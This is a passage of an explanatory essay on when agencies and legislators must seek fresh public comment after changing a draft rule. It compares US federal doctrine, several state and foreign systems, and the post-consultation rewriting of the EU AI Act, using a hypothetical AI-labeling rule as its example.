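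The union lost this argument in *United Mine Workers of America v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2010, FindLaw copy). The court relied on the notice's request for comment on the proposed space, "particularly in low mining heights". Once the agency had identified the problem and asked about it, it was free to choose a different solution. That request arguably decided the issue, since without it the union could have pointed to the agency's own plan to make low chambers longer.

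The union won another part of the case, on a provision that the agency had barely changed. A federal research institute had advised that miners practice using the chambers every three months, but the agency required practice only once a year. In one of the institute's experiments with breathing apparatus, 70 percent of miners who practiced quarterly stayed proficient, compared with 10 percent of those who went a year without practice. The agency cited its "knowledge and expertise" without explaining further, so the court ordered it to give reasons. Challengers who lose the argument over notice can still win by showing that the agency failed to explain its decision, a duty that applies whether or not the text has changed.

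### Did the agency reverse itself?

Rogers's 2005 case was also about mines. An existing rule limited how fast air could flow through the tunnels that hold coal conveyor belts. In 2003 the agency proposed to drop the limit, citing research that faster air cools a developing fire and dilutes dangerous gases. The only speed in the relevant part of the proposal was a *minimum* of 300 feet per minute at one point in the ventilation system. The final rule set a *maximum* of 500 feet per minute in the belt tunnel, unless the mine had approval to exceed it. People at the hearings had urged the agency to set a cap, but nobody had suggested 500, and the agency's advisory committee had discussed only maximums of 1,200 and above. The court struck the cap down because a mining company could hardly have guessed that the agency would abandon a position it had just defended with evidence.

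Later that year the court went further in *Environmental Integrity Project v. Environmental Protection Agency*, where Judge Sentelle (2005) called the EPA's reversal of its own proposal a "surprise switcheroo". In 2000 the EPA had decided that states could add pollution monitoring to a factory's permit whenever the existing monitoring was too weak, and in 2002 it proposed to write this interpretation into its regulations. After comments complained that case-by-case reviews would waste time, the EPA left the regulations unchanged and announced that they meant the opposite, so that states could not add monitoring if a permit already required some.

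The EPA replied, reasonably, that its notice had discussed the opposite interpretation, if only to reject it. Sentelle objected that this reasoning would let an agency mention and reject a long list of alternatives, then adopt whichever one it liked, even though readers need to be able to trust what the agency tells them is open.

This is not easy to square with *Coke*, decided two years later. There too, the agency proposed one thing and ended up with roughly its opposite, and the Supreme Court found that foreseeable. One can reconcile the cases because Sentelle accepted that an agency may always decline to adopt its proposal, and objected only that the EPA had gone on to impose a new binding interpretation. But the workers in *Coke* also lost protection that the proposal would have given them, and a lawyer advising an agency today would have some trouble distinguishing a permissible withdrawal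 from a forbidden reversal.

### What would the challenger have said?

Even when an agency violates section 553, another part of the Act requires courts to disregard harmless errors, so judges usually ask what the challenger would have told the agency. The miners' union in the refuge case had no good answer. It had already argued for 85 cubic feet in every refuge and described the heat and stress of confinement, and it brought no new evidence to court. Similarly, Coffin thought the pesticide makers might have commented "in greater volume or more vociferously" but would have said much the same things.

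In the ventilation case, the agency argued unsuccessfully that any error was harmless because the company now had permission to exceed the cap. Inspectors had cited the company for breaking the cap before it got permission, and the company said it could lose that permission at a later review. The company had also lost the chance to describe its own experience with air speeds.

The answers are fairly clear for two of the labeling rule's three changes. The five-second label would survive a challenge, because the notice proposed a label and broadcasters commented on its duration. The audio clause would probably fail if the notice discussed only video. The platform could explain what it would have said about synthetic narrators and the cost of labeling a catalogue. If the notice had asked whether to cover other media, the platform would probably lose.

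How a court would treat the exemption for paid advertising is harder to predict, but courts tend to be lenient when an agency adopts only part of what it proposed.

 

Supporters of labeling advertisements had notice that the agency might adopt a narrower rule than its draft, and they could have defended full coverage. The change made at the trade ministry's insistence, with no public reason, may therefore be safer in court than the one made in response to a real event. The doctrine protects fair warning and, to a lesser extent, the flow of information to the agency, but it does little to reveal who asked for a change.

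### When the facts change after the comments close

An agency may keep its approach but gather new evidence for it. The pesticide makers complained about this as well, because the EPA had tightened many limits using data it gathered after publishing the interim rules. Coffin called this the harder part of the case. He accepted that the numbers determine whether a factory is breaking the law, and that the public should be able to comment on them if possible. But new data always arrive during a comment period, and agencies would have a reason to ignore them if each batch required another round of comment.

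He therefore looked at what the companies already knew. Seven of the nine plants used to set the final limits had appeared in the earlier documents, and those seven supplied about 82 percent of the data points. The EPA had also disclosed its method of calculation, which stayed substantially the same, so the companies could have applied it to their own figures and submitted the results. On this view, an agency may update its numbers without seeking comment again, but its case for skipping a second round is much weaker if it changes the method.

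*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerns a rule whose circumstances changed. The EPA designed a single plan to stop ozone pollution from drifting across state lines, with limits on industry that it judged cost-effective for a whole group of states. Commenters warned that the EPA would have to redo its assessment if some states dropped out. The final plan covered 23 states. It depended on the EPA's rejection of those states' own plans, and courts suspended the rejections for 12 of the 23.

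The Supreme Court voted five to four to put the plan on hold for the parties that had challenged it. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits still made sense for the states that remained. The agency had added a clause keeping the plan in force if some states left, but the clause did not provide that explanation. Justice Barrett, dissenting, doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly or that the limits depended on the number of states.

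The Court applied the duty to respond to comments, not the logical outgrowth test, and it did not order a second round. Its decision makes an early warning more valuable if events later confirm it. Suppose a commenter had warned the labeling agency in spring that fakers would switch to audio if only video needed a label, and they then did. Adding audio without a new notice might fail the logical outgrowth test, but leaving it out without responding to the comment might fail under *Ohio*. The agency's safest course would probably be to answer the comment, finish the video rule and propose a separate one for audio.

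In 2025, a court required fresh comment because an estimate had changed. The Federal Trade Commission had adopted a "click to cancel" rule to make subscriptions as easy to end as to start. A statute specific to that agency requires a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives when a rule will have an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million. The commission first estimated a smaller effect and skipped the analysis. Its hearing officer later found that the effect would exceed the threshold, but the commission published only a final analysis. In *Custom Communications v. Federal Trade Commission*, the appeals court in St. Louis vacated the whole rule because businesses had lost their chance to comment on a preliminary analysis. The court worried that agencies could otherwise avoid doing one by starting with a low estimate.

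### Does the doctrine make rules worse?

The most common complaint is that the requirement discourages agencies from changing a rule in response to comments. An agency that learns something important from the comments can improve its rule and risk losing in court, spend months on another round, or leave the draft alone, which is the easiest option. An agency that foresees the problem can instead write a notice so broad that almost any final rule will seem to follow from it. This protects the agency but gives readers little to comment on.

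Both parts of this argument have some merit, but the evidence that agencies avoid changing their drafts is not strong. The counts by Spangher and colleagues and by Fan and Yao differ on many points, yet both found that a little under half of proposed provisions survive unchanged. If agencies feared every edit, they would presumably leave more of their drafts alone. Still, counts of changes don't include the improvements that an agency considered and gave up, which are what concern the critics.

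Defenders of the doctrine have a better answer on vague notices. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the Washington court has warned that a notice can be too general, and that an agency must describe the alternatives it is considering "with reasonable specificity". The department's example is a rule on truck drivers' rest, where the regulator listed several ways to split time in a sleeping berth and asked whether drivers would still need a second rest period. A question like that gives real warning. But an agency can add such questions with almost no effort, even though they are expensive for a small organization to answer, and a notice with two hundred of them would cover too many possible changes to be a useful warning. Courts have no obvious way to tell when an agency has asked too many.

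Critics also find the doctrine hard to predict, and on this point they seem to be right. In both mining cases, the agency told readers how it planned to handle a problem and then did something quite different. It won the refuge case and lost the ventilation case, largely because of how it had worded its requests for comment. Judges also use two tests that can conflict: whether people should have anticipated the change, and whether a new round would give them their first chance to say something useful. For example, anyone could have anticipated a shorter label, but a new round might still be the first chance to tell the agency that viewers don't notice a label that lasts five seconds.

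The defense of this flexible standard is that any clearer rule would be worse. Requiring another round of comment after every substantive change would lead to the endless rounds that judges have warned about since the 1970s, while never requiring one would make the first round optional. Agencies that are in doubt can also remove the uncertainty by issuing a short supplementary notice. The two weeks that the EPA allowed in the case Rogers described were barely enough. This defense is fair, but it doesn't explain why the same court should need two versions of the standard.

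### The quarrel with Vermont Yankee

The most fundamental objection to the test is that judges had no authority to create it. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision that had faulted nuclear regulators for using inadequate procedures to make a rule on the environmental effects of reactor fuel. The Court held that section 553 generally sets the maximum procedure that courts may require. Agencies can add procedures, but judges may not impose them on the grounds that they would produce better rules. The statute never mentions a second round of comment, so requiring one looks very much like the kind of added procedure the Court had forbidden.

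Defenders answer that courts are only interpreting the word "notice". This is plainly correct when a notice on video labels is followed by a rule on fishing quotas, but it is less convincing when the final rule stays within the subject of the notice. The Department of Agriculture had announced that it was revising a list of foods that included flavored milk. A literal reader of the phrase "subjects and issues involved" could well think that this was enough. The court's best response is that the notice was misleading in context, because its detailed discussion of sugar drew attention away from flavored milk.

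Rehnquist wrote *Vermont Yankee* and, two years later, the dissent in *Eli Lilly*, so he evidently did not think the first case had settled the second. The Court has since relied on *Vermont Yankee* to reject some related doctrines. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), it struck down a D.C. Circuit rule that required agencies to use notice and comment before changing a settled interpretation of their own regulations. Sentelle had relied on that rule in the monitoring case, so part of his reasoning no longer stands. An agency that merely reinterprets an existing regulation now has a good argument that it need not seek public comment.

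The logical outgrowth test has survived, and *Coke* makes the Court unlikely to discard it outright. The requirement that agencies let the public comment on new data seems more vulnerable. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in 2008 that a closely related duty to disclose technical studies had no basis in the text of section 553. AI rules may depend on test results that go out of date within months, so losing that duty could matter more for them than any change to the logical outgrowth test.

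### Where the doctrine stops

Section 553 applies to federal agencies, not to Congress or state legislatures, so the logical outgrowth test does not apply to an amendment that doubles the scope of an AI bill the night before a vote. States have their own rules for their own agencies. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under the Act, so the Act does not cover executive orders either.

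The section also exempts much of what agencies themselves do, including general statements of policy, rules that only interpret existing law, and matters relating to grants and contracts. It also lets an agency skip notice for "good cause". The 2024 American consultation on downloadable AI models that Aaronson and Moreno examined led to a report with no binding rules, so the agency could have reversed every position between the consultation and the report without having to hold a second round.

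Even when the doctrine applies, the remedy is slow. The court struck down the ventilation cap nearly 14 months after the agency issued it, and the EPA's monitoring interpretation after more than 20 months. The chocolate makers waited over four years. In the hazardous waste case, the court ruled in December 1991 on rules the EPA had issued in May 1980. That delay was exceptional, because the parties spent years in settlement talks, but the rules stayed in force throughout. A court can suspend a rule while it considers the case, as the Supreme Court did in *Ohio*, but challengers must show that they will probably win and that waiting would harm them.

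Winning in court may not change much, either. A few months after the court threw out the mixture rule for lack of notice, the EPA reinstated it temporarily, and eventually made it permanent. Even if a court ruled in two years, the audiobook platform would probably have labeled its catalogue by then, and the agency could propose the same audio clause the next day, this time with thirty days for comment.

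## What other tests send a changed draft back to the public?

Federal judges apply the logical outgrowth test only after an agency has finished its rule and someone sues. Several other systems set out in advance which changes need another round of comment, often in a sentence or two of statute, but they use different criteria for what makes a change important enough.

In a variation on the labeling rule, the draft gives platforms eighteen months to start labeling AI-generated videos. After the comment period closes, the government calls an early election, and the agency cuts the deadline to three months but changes nothing else. The cut hardly affects a large platform that already labels such videos. A small video-sharing site that needs new software may have to switch off uploads until it is ready. It never commented on the deadline because eighteen months suited it.

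### California and New York

Under section 11346.8 of California's Government Code, an agency may make nonsubstantial or purely grammatical changes without further public comment. If a change is substantial but "sufficiently related" to the original text, the agency must publish the full new text, with the changes marked, for at least 15 days before adopting it. The agency must also respond, in its final statement of reasons, to any comments on the changes. A substantial change that is not sufficiently related needs a new notice and a full comment period of at least 45 days.

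Under section 42 of Title 1 of the California Code of Regulations, a change is sufficiently related if a reasonable member of the directly affected public could have seen from the notice that it might happen. This test is similar to logical outgrowth, but a federal agency can adopt a foreseeable change without further comment, while a California agency must still allow 15 days for comment. In California, any substantial change therefore gets a second round of comment, and foreseeability determines how long that round lasts. The main exception is for emergency regulations, which an agency can adopt first but which lapse unless it later completes the ordinary procedure.

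In New York, an agency that makes a "substantial revision" to a proposed rule must publish a notice of revised rulemaking and take comments again, even if the public could have predicted the change. The State Administrative Procedure Act defines a substantial revision as a change to a proposed rule that "materially alters its purpose, meaning or effect", and exempts changes that merely define or clarify the text.

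Editions of the act differ on the length of the comment rounds. Justia's *Rule Making Procedure* (2022) lists at least 60 days for the first and 45 for the second, while vLex's *N.Y. A.P.A. Law § 202 Rule Making Procedure* (2023) lists 45 and 30. Once an agency has published a revised version, it must compare any further changes with that version, not the original, so it may have to take comments again even if it restores the original text. Agencies can skip these steps in an emergency that threatens public health, safety or welfare.

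New York also treats delay more leniently than other changes. A separate provision in the State Senate's text stops agencies from using a simplified procedure to substantially revise a rule they have already adopted. The restriction does not apply to a change that only delays the rule's effective date.

### The "fundamental difference" test in English law

The four conditions for fair consultation that the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley* are known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case. None of them covers repeat consultation, so judges have used the general duty of fairness to decide when a public body must consult again. In *R (Smith) v East Kent Hospital NHS Trust* (2002), a dispute over hospital reorganization, Mr Justice Silber held that a public body must consult again only if there is a "fundamental difference" between the proposals it consulted on and those it now wants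 to adopt.

The threshold for consulting again is high because judges worried about endless consultation. In *Duffus*, an earlier case about health services in Shropshire, Mr Justice Schiemann warned that if courts readily ordered consultation on every change, authorities would either stop making changes or never reach a decision. He added that some people legitimately expect a decision.

*R (Keep Wythenshawe Special) v NHS Central Manchester* (2016) shows how hard the test is to meet. Health authorities in Greater Manchester had consulted on concentrating emergency surgery in fewer hospitals, and did not choose Wythenshawe Hospital. Its supporters argued, among other things, that the authorities had changed their approach to choosing hospitals after the consultation and should have consulted again. Mr Justice Dove rejected the challenge.

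A second round has no fixed length, but it must allow adequate time. The test applies only where a public body has a duty to consult or has chosen to do so. Even a claimant who proves unfairness may get no remedy, because since 2015 a court must normally refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the unfairness.

### The EU's list of changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* requires member states to send draft technical rules to the European Commission and then wait three months before adopting them, so that the Commission and other governments can object to barriers to trade. It covers products and online services, so it would normally apply to a national labeling rule for video platforms, but it does not cover rules on television and radio broadcasting. For online services, the wait grows to four months if the Commission or another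 government files a detailed objection, and to a year if the Commission finds that a pending EU law covers the same matter.

Article 5 requires a government to notify a draft again if it makes changes that significantly alter the draft's scope, shorten the planned timetable for implementation, add requirements or make the requirements more restrictive. On a strict reading, "significantly" qualifies only the change of scope, so shortening the timetable by a week would be enough. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* is less strict, referring to "substantial changes" and giving a shorter timetable as an example. A government that has to notify again must wait out a new standstill period.

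In *Sandström* (2010), a case about Swedish limits on jet skis, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government need not notify a draft again if it has only relaxed the conditions for using a product.

Under the directive, a government can skip the wait for urgent public health or safety reasons caused by serious and unforeseeable circumstances. For online services, it can also do so for reasons of public policy, especially to protect minors. It need not notify at all when it is only complying with a binding EU act, so national rules that only carry out the EU AI Act could be exempt. The directive binds only member states, so it does not require the EU's own institutions to reopen an EU law that changes late.

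The draft formally goes to governments, so this is not quite a public consultation. But the Commission puts drafts in a public database, and its handbook on the directive has a section on contributions from outsiders. The sanction for failing to notify is unusually strong. The same handbook covers the "inapplicability" of rules that a government never notified. The Court of Justice established in *CIA Security* (1996) that individuals can rely on this in national courts, so a company may be able to ignore such a rule before anyone strikes it down.

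### South Korea's partial second notice

South Korea's Administrative Procedures Act requires government bodies to give public notice of the legislation they draft, including bills that ministries prepare for the National Assembly. Under Article 41, a body must give notice again if it later makes an important change, such as adding content that directly affects people's lives. A presidential decree specifies which changes count as important. The body only has to give notice of the changed part, so commenters don't have to reread the whole text and are less likely to reopen settled points.

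The act sets no special length for a second notice. The ordinary minimum is 40 days, or 20 for local rules, and a body can go below it in special circumstances. It can skip the notice entirely if the matter is urgent or if notice would seriously harm public safety or welfare. It can also skip it if the text only carries out a higher law, changes only wording, or does not affect people's rights, duties or daily lives. Many late changes to AI rules could plausibly count as urgent, so whether the public gets a second notice depends largely on how strictly officials read the urgency exception.

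### The evidence rule that needed a second round

American federal courts also write rules, for example on which evidence a jury may see. The Administrative Procedure Act does not treat courts as agencies, so section 553 does not apply to these rules. Committees of judges, lawyers and professors draft them, and the public normally has at least six months to comment on a proposal. Under the judiciary's procedures, a committee that makes substantial changes afterward should publish the proposal again, unless it decides that republication is unnecessary for adequate comment and would not help its work. The second comment period also normally lasts six months, but the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, can shorten it.

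A proposed rule on AI evidence shows the drawback of this. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and tells the jury that it matched the defendant. If an expert relied on the program, Rule 702 would require proof that the method was reliable. But the officer only ran the program, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. The committee on evidence rules therefore proposed Rule 707. As Law360 reported in May 2025, the proposed rule would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments.

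The comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. The committee had received no comments when it met on November 5, nearly twelve weeks in, according to the minutes in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). By the end it had more than 70 written comments and testimony from two hearings. People evidently wrote close to the deadline, which suggests that a second round could be much shorter than six months without losing many comments.

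*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the comments changed the draft considerably. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, so the new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and defines it. The new draft also requires advance notice to the other side, as some commenters had asked. Commenters disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for the system. The committee preferred a compromise in which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system works, but a court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

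The committee agreed in May 2026 that the new version "would require re-publication were it to go forward". A federal agency with this history could argue with some confidence that its new text was a logical outgrowth of the old one, since nearly every edit answered a comment. Requiring re-publication still seems right. The original draft let parties prove reliability without an expert, so litigants who cannot afford one had less reason to object to it. Under the new version, they may be unable to use AI evidence at all.

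However, the committee did not republish the draft. It decided to first have technologists and lawyers examine it at the autumn meeting, partly to find out whether the courts need a rule at all. In June, the Standing Committee also took no action and left the proposal for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

A second round of comment would delay the rule by about a year, and the doubts about whether to have a rule at all delay it by at least another. New court rules take effect on December 1 at the earliest, and the Supreme Court must send them to Congress by May 1 of the same year. If the committee had given the original rule final approval in May 2026, it could have taken effect in December 2027. Republishing the new version that summer would have moved the date to December 2028. Waiting for the experts and publishing in summer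 2027 moves it to December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) similarly estimated that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect.

Those doubts have some basis. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait, but that many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal trials. If the latter group is right, the delay harms defendants.

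The committee has tried to avoid a similar delay for deepfakes. It has drafted a separate rule on fabricated evidence and intends to hold it until courts need it. It saw no need to act yet, partly because few judges had encountered the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Having the text ready saves drafting time, but the public has not yet had a formal period to comment on it. Unless the Standing Committee shortens the procedure, the rule would still need six months of comment and then the usual approvals.

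PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* reported that the evidence committee would hold its autumn meeting in Boston on October 15. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group backed by corporations and defense lawyers, described the planned symposium in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* as an evaluation of whether either rule was necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Rule 707 may therefore never get its second round of public comment.

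### One deadline under six tests

The shortened labeling deadline would fare differently in each system.

| System | What triggers a second round | Length of the second round | Would the cut from 18 months to 3 go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any substantial change | At least 15 days if foreseeable, otherwise 45 | Yes, probably for 15 days |
| New York | A material change in purpose, meaning or effect | At least 30 or 45 days | Almost certainly |
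| UK courts | A fundamental difference from the proposal | Adequate time | Uncertain, probably not |
| EU directive | Significantly altered scope, a shorter timetable, or new or stricter requirements | Three months or more | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| South Korea | An important change | Normally at least 40 days | Uncertain, probably yes |
| US federal judiciary | A substantial change, unless more comment would not help | Normally six months | Uncertain |

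In California, the changed draft would go back for public comment, and only the length of the comment period is uncertain. Anyone who reads a compliance date in a draft can guess that it might change, so 15 days would probably be enough. But if the notice had explained in detail why platforms needed eighteen months, the small video site could argue that nobody would have expected three months, and ask for 45 days to comment.

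In England, the agency would point out that platforms still have to do exactly what the draft described. The video site's best reply is that a duty it cannot meet in time amounts to a temporary ban on part of its business, which is a different proposal from the draft. A court might accept this argument if the site had good evidence, but the case law doesn't favor it.

South Korea's law gives adding content as its example of an important change, but it does not limit important changes to additions. Although the agency has added nothing here, moving the deadline fifteen months earlier directly affects what people must do. The agency's stronger argument is probably that the early election makes the matter urgent.

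The judiciary cannot regulate platforms, so the equivalent example is a rule for litigants. Suppose a draft gives parties ninety days to label the AI-generated parts of their exhibits, and the committee cuts this to ten. Most lawyers would call that change substantial, but if commenters had already argued about how long labeling takes, the committee could reasonably decide that it needed no further comment.

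The EU directive gives the clearest answer because it explicitly covers this change. It is also awkward for an agency in a hurry, which must wait three months before adopting a rule that gives platforms three months to comply. The early election might not excuse the agency from waiting, because the urgency exception requires serious and unforeseeable circumstances.

### Foreseeability, size or direction

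Lawmakers can base the decision to send a changed draft back to the public on whether people could have foreseen the change, how large it is, or whether it makes the rule stricter or looser.

Foreseeability best fits the purpose of fair warning. It protects the audiobook platform, whose lawyer had no reason to expect a duty on audio, and it lets an agency make changes that everyone expected. But the result depends on the wording of the notice, which the agency controls. The test also does little to help people who were content with the draft. The small video site could have foreseen that the deadline might move, but it had no particular reason to write in and defend a date it liked. If everyone had to defend every clause that suited them, agencies would receive many more comments, mostly about clauses they never meant to change.

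A test based on size doesn't depend on what a reasonable reader would have guessed, so it catches a change that does great harm even if a shrewd lawyer could have predicted it. But someone has to decide how to measure size. The length of the edit doesn't work, as the one-word change to the South African medicines bill showed. The effect of the edit is a better measure, but it can differ from one party to another. The shortened deadline hardly affects the large platform but may stop the small site's uploads. The threshold matters too, since the same edit could go back to the public under New York's "materially" but not under England's "fundamental". A size test is also hardest on an agency that learns a lot from the comments and rewrites its rule accordingly, as the evidence committee did.

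The easiest thing to check is whether a change makes a rule stricter or looser. An official can see that three months is less than eighteen without asking what anyone expected or how much harm the change will do. A test that catches only stricter rules protects companies from new burdens they had no chance to discuss, and lets an agency relax a rule quickly when commenters show that it was too strict.

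Relaxing a rule also leaves some people worse off. If the labeling agency had extended the deadline to three years, people who appear in fake videos would have waited another eighteen months for labels, and a test triggered only by stricter changes would not have given them a second round of comment. The exemption for paid advertising, which the trade ministry obtained without a public reason, could also pass without a second round. This bias makes sense in a directive meant to keep trade open between member states, but it would be harder to defend in a general law on public consultation. The bias also gives an agency a reason to publish the strictest version it can think of and bargain down from there, since later concessions would cause no delay.

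California's test combines these features. The size of the change determines whether there is a second round, and foreseeability determines how long it lasts. This is probably the most sensible of the six arrangements, because a test that catches many changes is tolerable only if the extra round is short. The judiciary also sends back substantial changes, but its normal comment period is six months, so each improvement to a draft can add a year. English courts avoid that delay by ordering few second rounds, but people in the position of the small video site bear the risk. California's 15 days would give the site time to read the new deadline and object to it, but it might struggle to get a reliable estimate of what the software would cost.

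## How was the EU AI Act rewritten after its consultations?

The EU directive that requires governments to re-notify a draft they have tightened does not apply to the EU's own laws, such as the AI Act. The Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Legislators have twice made large changes to it after consultation. Between 2021 and 2023 they added duties for the makers of large AI models, which the original draft did not mention. In 2026 they postponed the high-risk duties and added a ban that nobody had proposed when the consultation closed.

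The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds the main public consultation, often before there is a draft to read, and then publishes a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from all three then agree on one text in meetings called trilogues, which are closed to the public.

### A law about uses and a model without a fixed use

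The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and took comments until June 14. The Commission asked whether new rules should cover only high-risk uses, what requirements high-risk systems should meet, and whether to restrict facial recognition in public places. More than 1,200 people and organizations responded. Three days before the deadline, OpenAI began offering outside developers access to its language model GPT-3. Few respondents probably had such models in mind, and there was little in the White Paper to prompt comments about them.

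The April 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Software that ranks job applicants was high-risk because employers would use it to decide whom to hire. A language model can rank applicants, but it can also write poems or summarize contracts, so it has no single intended purpose. The proposal had no separate rules for such models and placed hardly any duties on the companies that made them.

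The Commission took feedback on this text until August 2021 and received about 300 submissions. Some respondents noticed the gap, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, which asked for the law to cover general-purpose systems. But nobody could argue that a threshold was too low or a reporting duty too vague, because the draft contained neither for these systems.

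The Council took up general-purpose systems in November 2021, when a compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired its meetings, stated that such systems would not by themselves fall under the Act. But the Council's position of December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses. Before those duties took effect, the Commission would have had to consult, assess their impact and specify how they should apply.

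Parliament was less willing to wait, and in June 2023 it voted to write duties for developers of "foundation models" directly into the law. These developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The trilogue ended on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks, with rules that matched neither position. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than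 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Companies had fair warning that some duties were coming, since the Council and Parliament had both published their positions and the duties did not apply until August 2025. They had much less warning of what the duties would be, and the computation threshold is the clearest example. Experts could have told the Commission in 2021 that the amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, or that more efficient training would soon make the threshold obsolete, but no text had suggested measuring computation. The final Act also dropped the Council's plan for a further consultation and impact assessment before any duties applied, although it left much of the detail to a later code of practice.

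Leaving large models out because they were not in the 2021 draft would have been a poor way to respect the people who commented on it, since by 2023 these were the AI products most people knew. But in the year between the Council's position and the final deal, the Commission could have published a short paper on general-purpose models and taken comments on it for eight weeks.

### What EU law asks of legislators who amend

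The main rules are in a 2016 agreement on better lawmaking between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It commits the Commission to assess the impact of proposals that are likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and to consult as widely as possible when it does so. The commitment for later changes is much weaker. Parliament and the Council are to assess the impact of their own "substantial" amendments when they consider this appropriate and necessary. Each also decides what counts as substantial, which gives it a second way to avoid an assessment. Under the agreement, assessments must not unduly delay lawmaking or limit the power to amend, and a second public consultation is not required.

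The Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not examine the duties on general-purpose models, and neither Parliament nor the Council published a comparable assessment when they added those duties.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has mostly let legislators decide whether a law needs an impact assessment. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019, case C-482/17), it considered a firearms law that the Commission had proposed without an assessment, days after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The Court held that a law likely to have significant effects normally needs an assessment. But legislators can skip it in special circumstances if they have enough information, from any public source, to judge whether the measure is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim and goes no further than necessary.

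A year earlier, the Court had ruled on a change made during the legislative process. The Commission had proposed a reserve for the EU's carbon market that would start in 2021, and legislators moved the start to 2019. Poland complained that the Commission's assessment had not covered the earlier date. The Court rejected the complaint because legislators could also rely on information that had emerged during the process.

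In October 2024, however, the Court enforced the requirement against a late amendment. Parliament and the Council had amended a road transport law to require trucks to return to their home base every eight weeks. Several countries sued, and the Court annulled the rule because the two institutions could not show that they had enough information to judge its effects.

Legislators therefore need evidence for a late change, but an internal study can provide it as well as a public consultation can. The rule helps keep legislators informed, but it doesn't require anyone to warn the people affected or reveal who asked for the amendment. It is also of limited use to a firm like the audiobook platform, because companies usually can't challenge an EU law directly, as governments can. They usually have to break or contest the law at home and persuade a national court to refer the question.

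### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2025 the Commission began to use omnibuses, single bills that amend several laws, to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. It took evidence on a planned digital omnibus from September 16 to October 14. The proposal on AI followed on November 19, five weeks after the deadline.

According to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the four-week call for evidence drew 513 responses. Three consultations in the spring on an AI strategy, data and cybersecurity, which had included questions about simplification, drew another 718, and a panel of small firms produced 106. People were again responding to a plan. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the call as announcing a bill that would ensure the smooth application of the AI Act, help medium-sized companies and clarify how the Act fits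 with other laws.

Several business groups asked the Commission to revise the dates for the high-risk duties, while nongovernmental organizations and citizens saw no need to. Small firms mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Both supporters and opponents of a delay therefore had a chance to comment on the idea before the Commission proposed one.

The table compares the original Act with the Commission's proposal and the law that the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

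| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Apply from August 2, 2026 | Apply six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products such as toys | Apply from August 2, 2027 | Apply twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest | Apply from August 2, 2028 |
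| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | The Commission and governments encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems in high-risk fields that their makers consider harmless | Makers must register them | No registration | Makers must register them, with fewer details |
| AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | The Act applies directly | Mostly moved to the EU's machinery law |
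| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The new dates are an easy case because anyone who read the proposal could see that the duties might start as late as December 2027, and could object. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that became law. Companies gained certainty, but people who might suffer from a biased hiring system lost the chance of an earlier start.

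Late amendments restored part of the registration and staff knowledge requirements that the Commission had wanted to remove. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed both removals in a joint opinion in January 2026, and civil society groups campaigned to bring registration back. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) points out that the Commission expected ending registration to save only about €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total. The Commission had not estimated what regulators and the public would lose. Some of the consultation's strongest critics thus got part of what they wanted from changes made after it.

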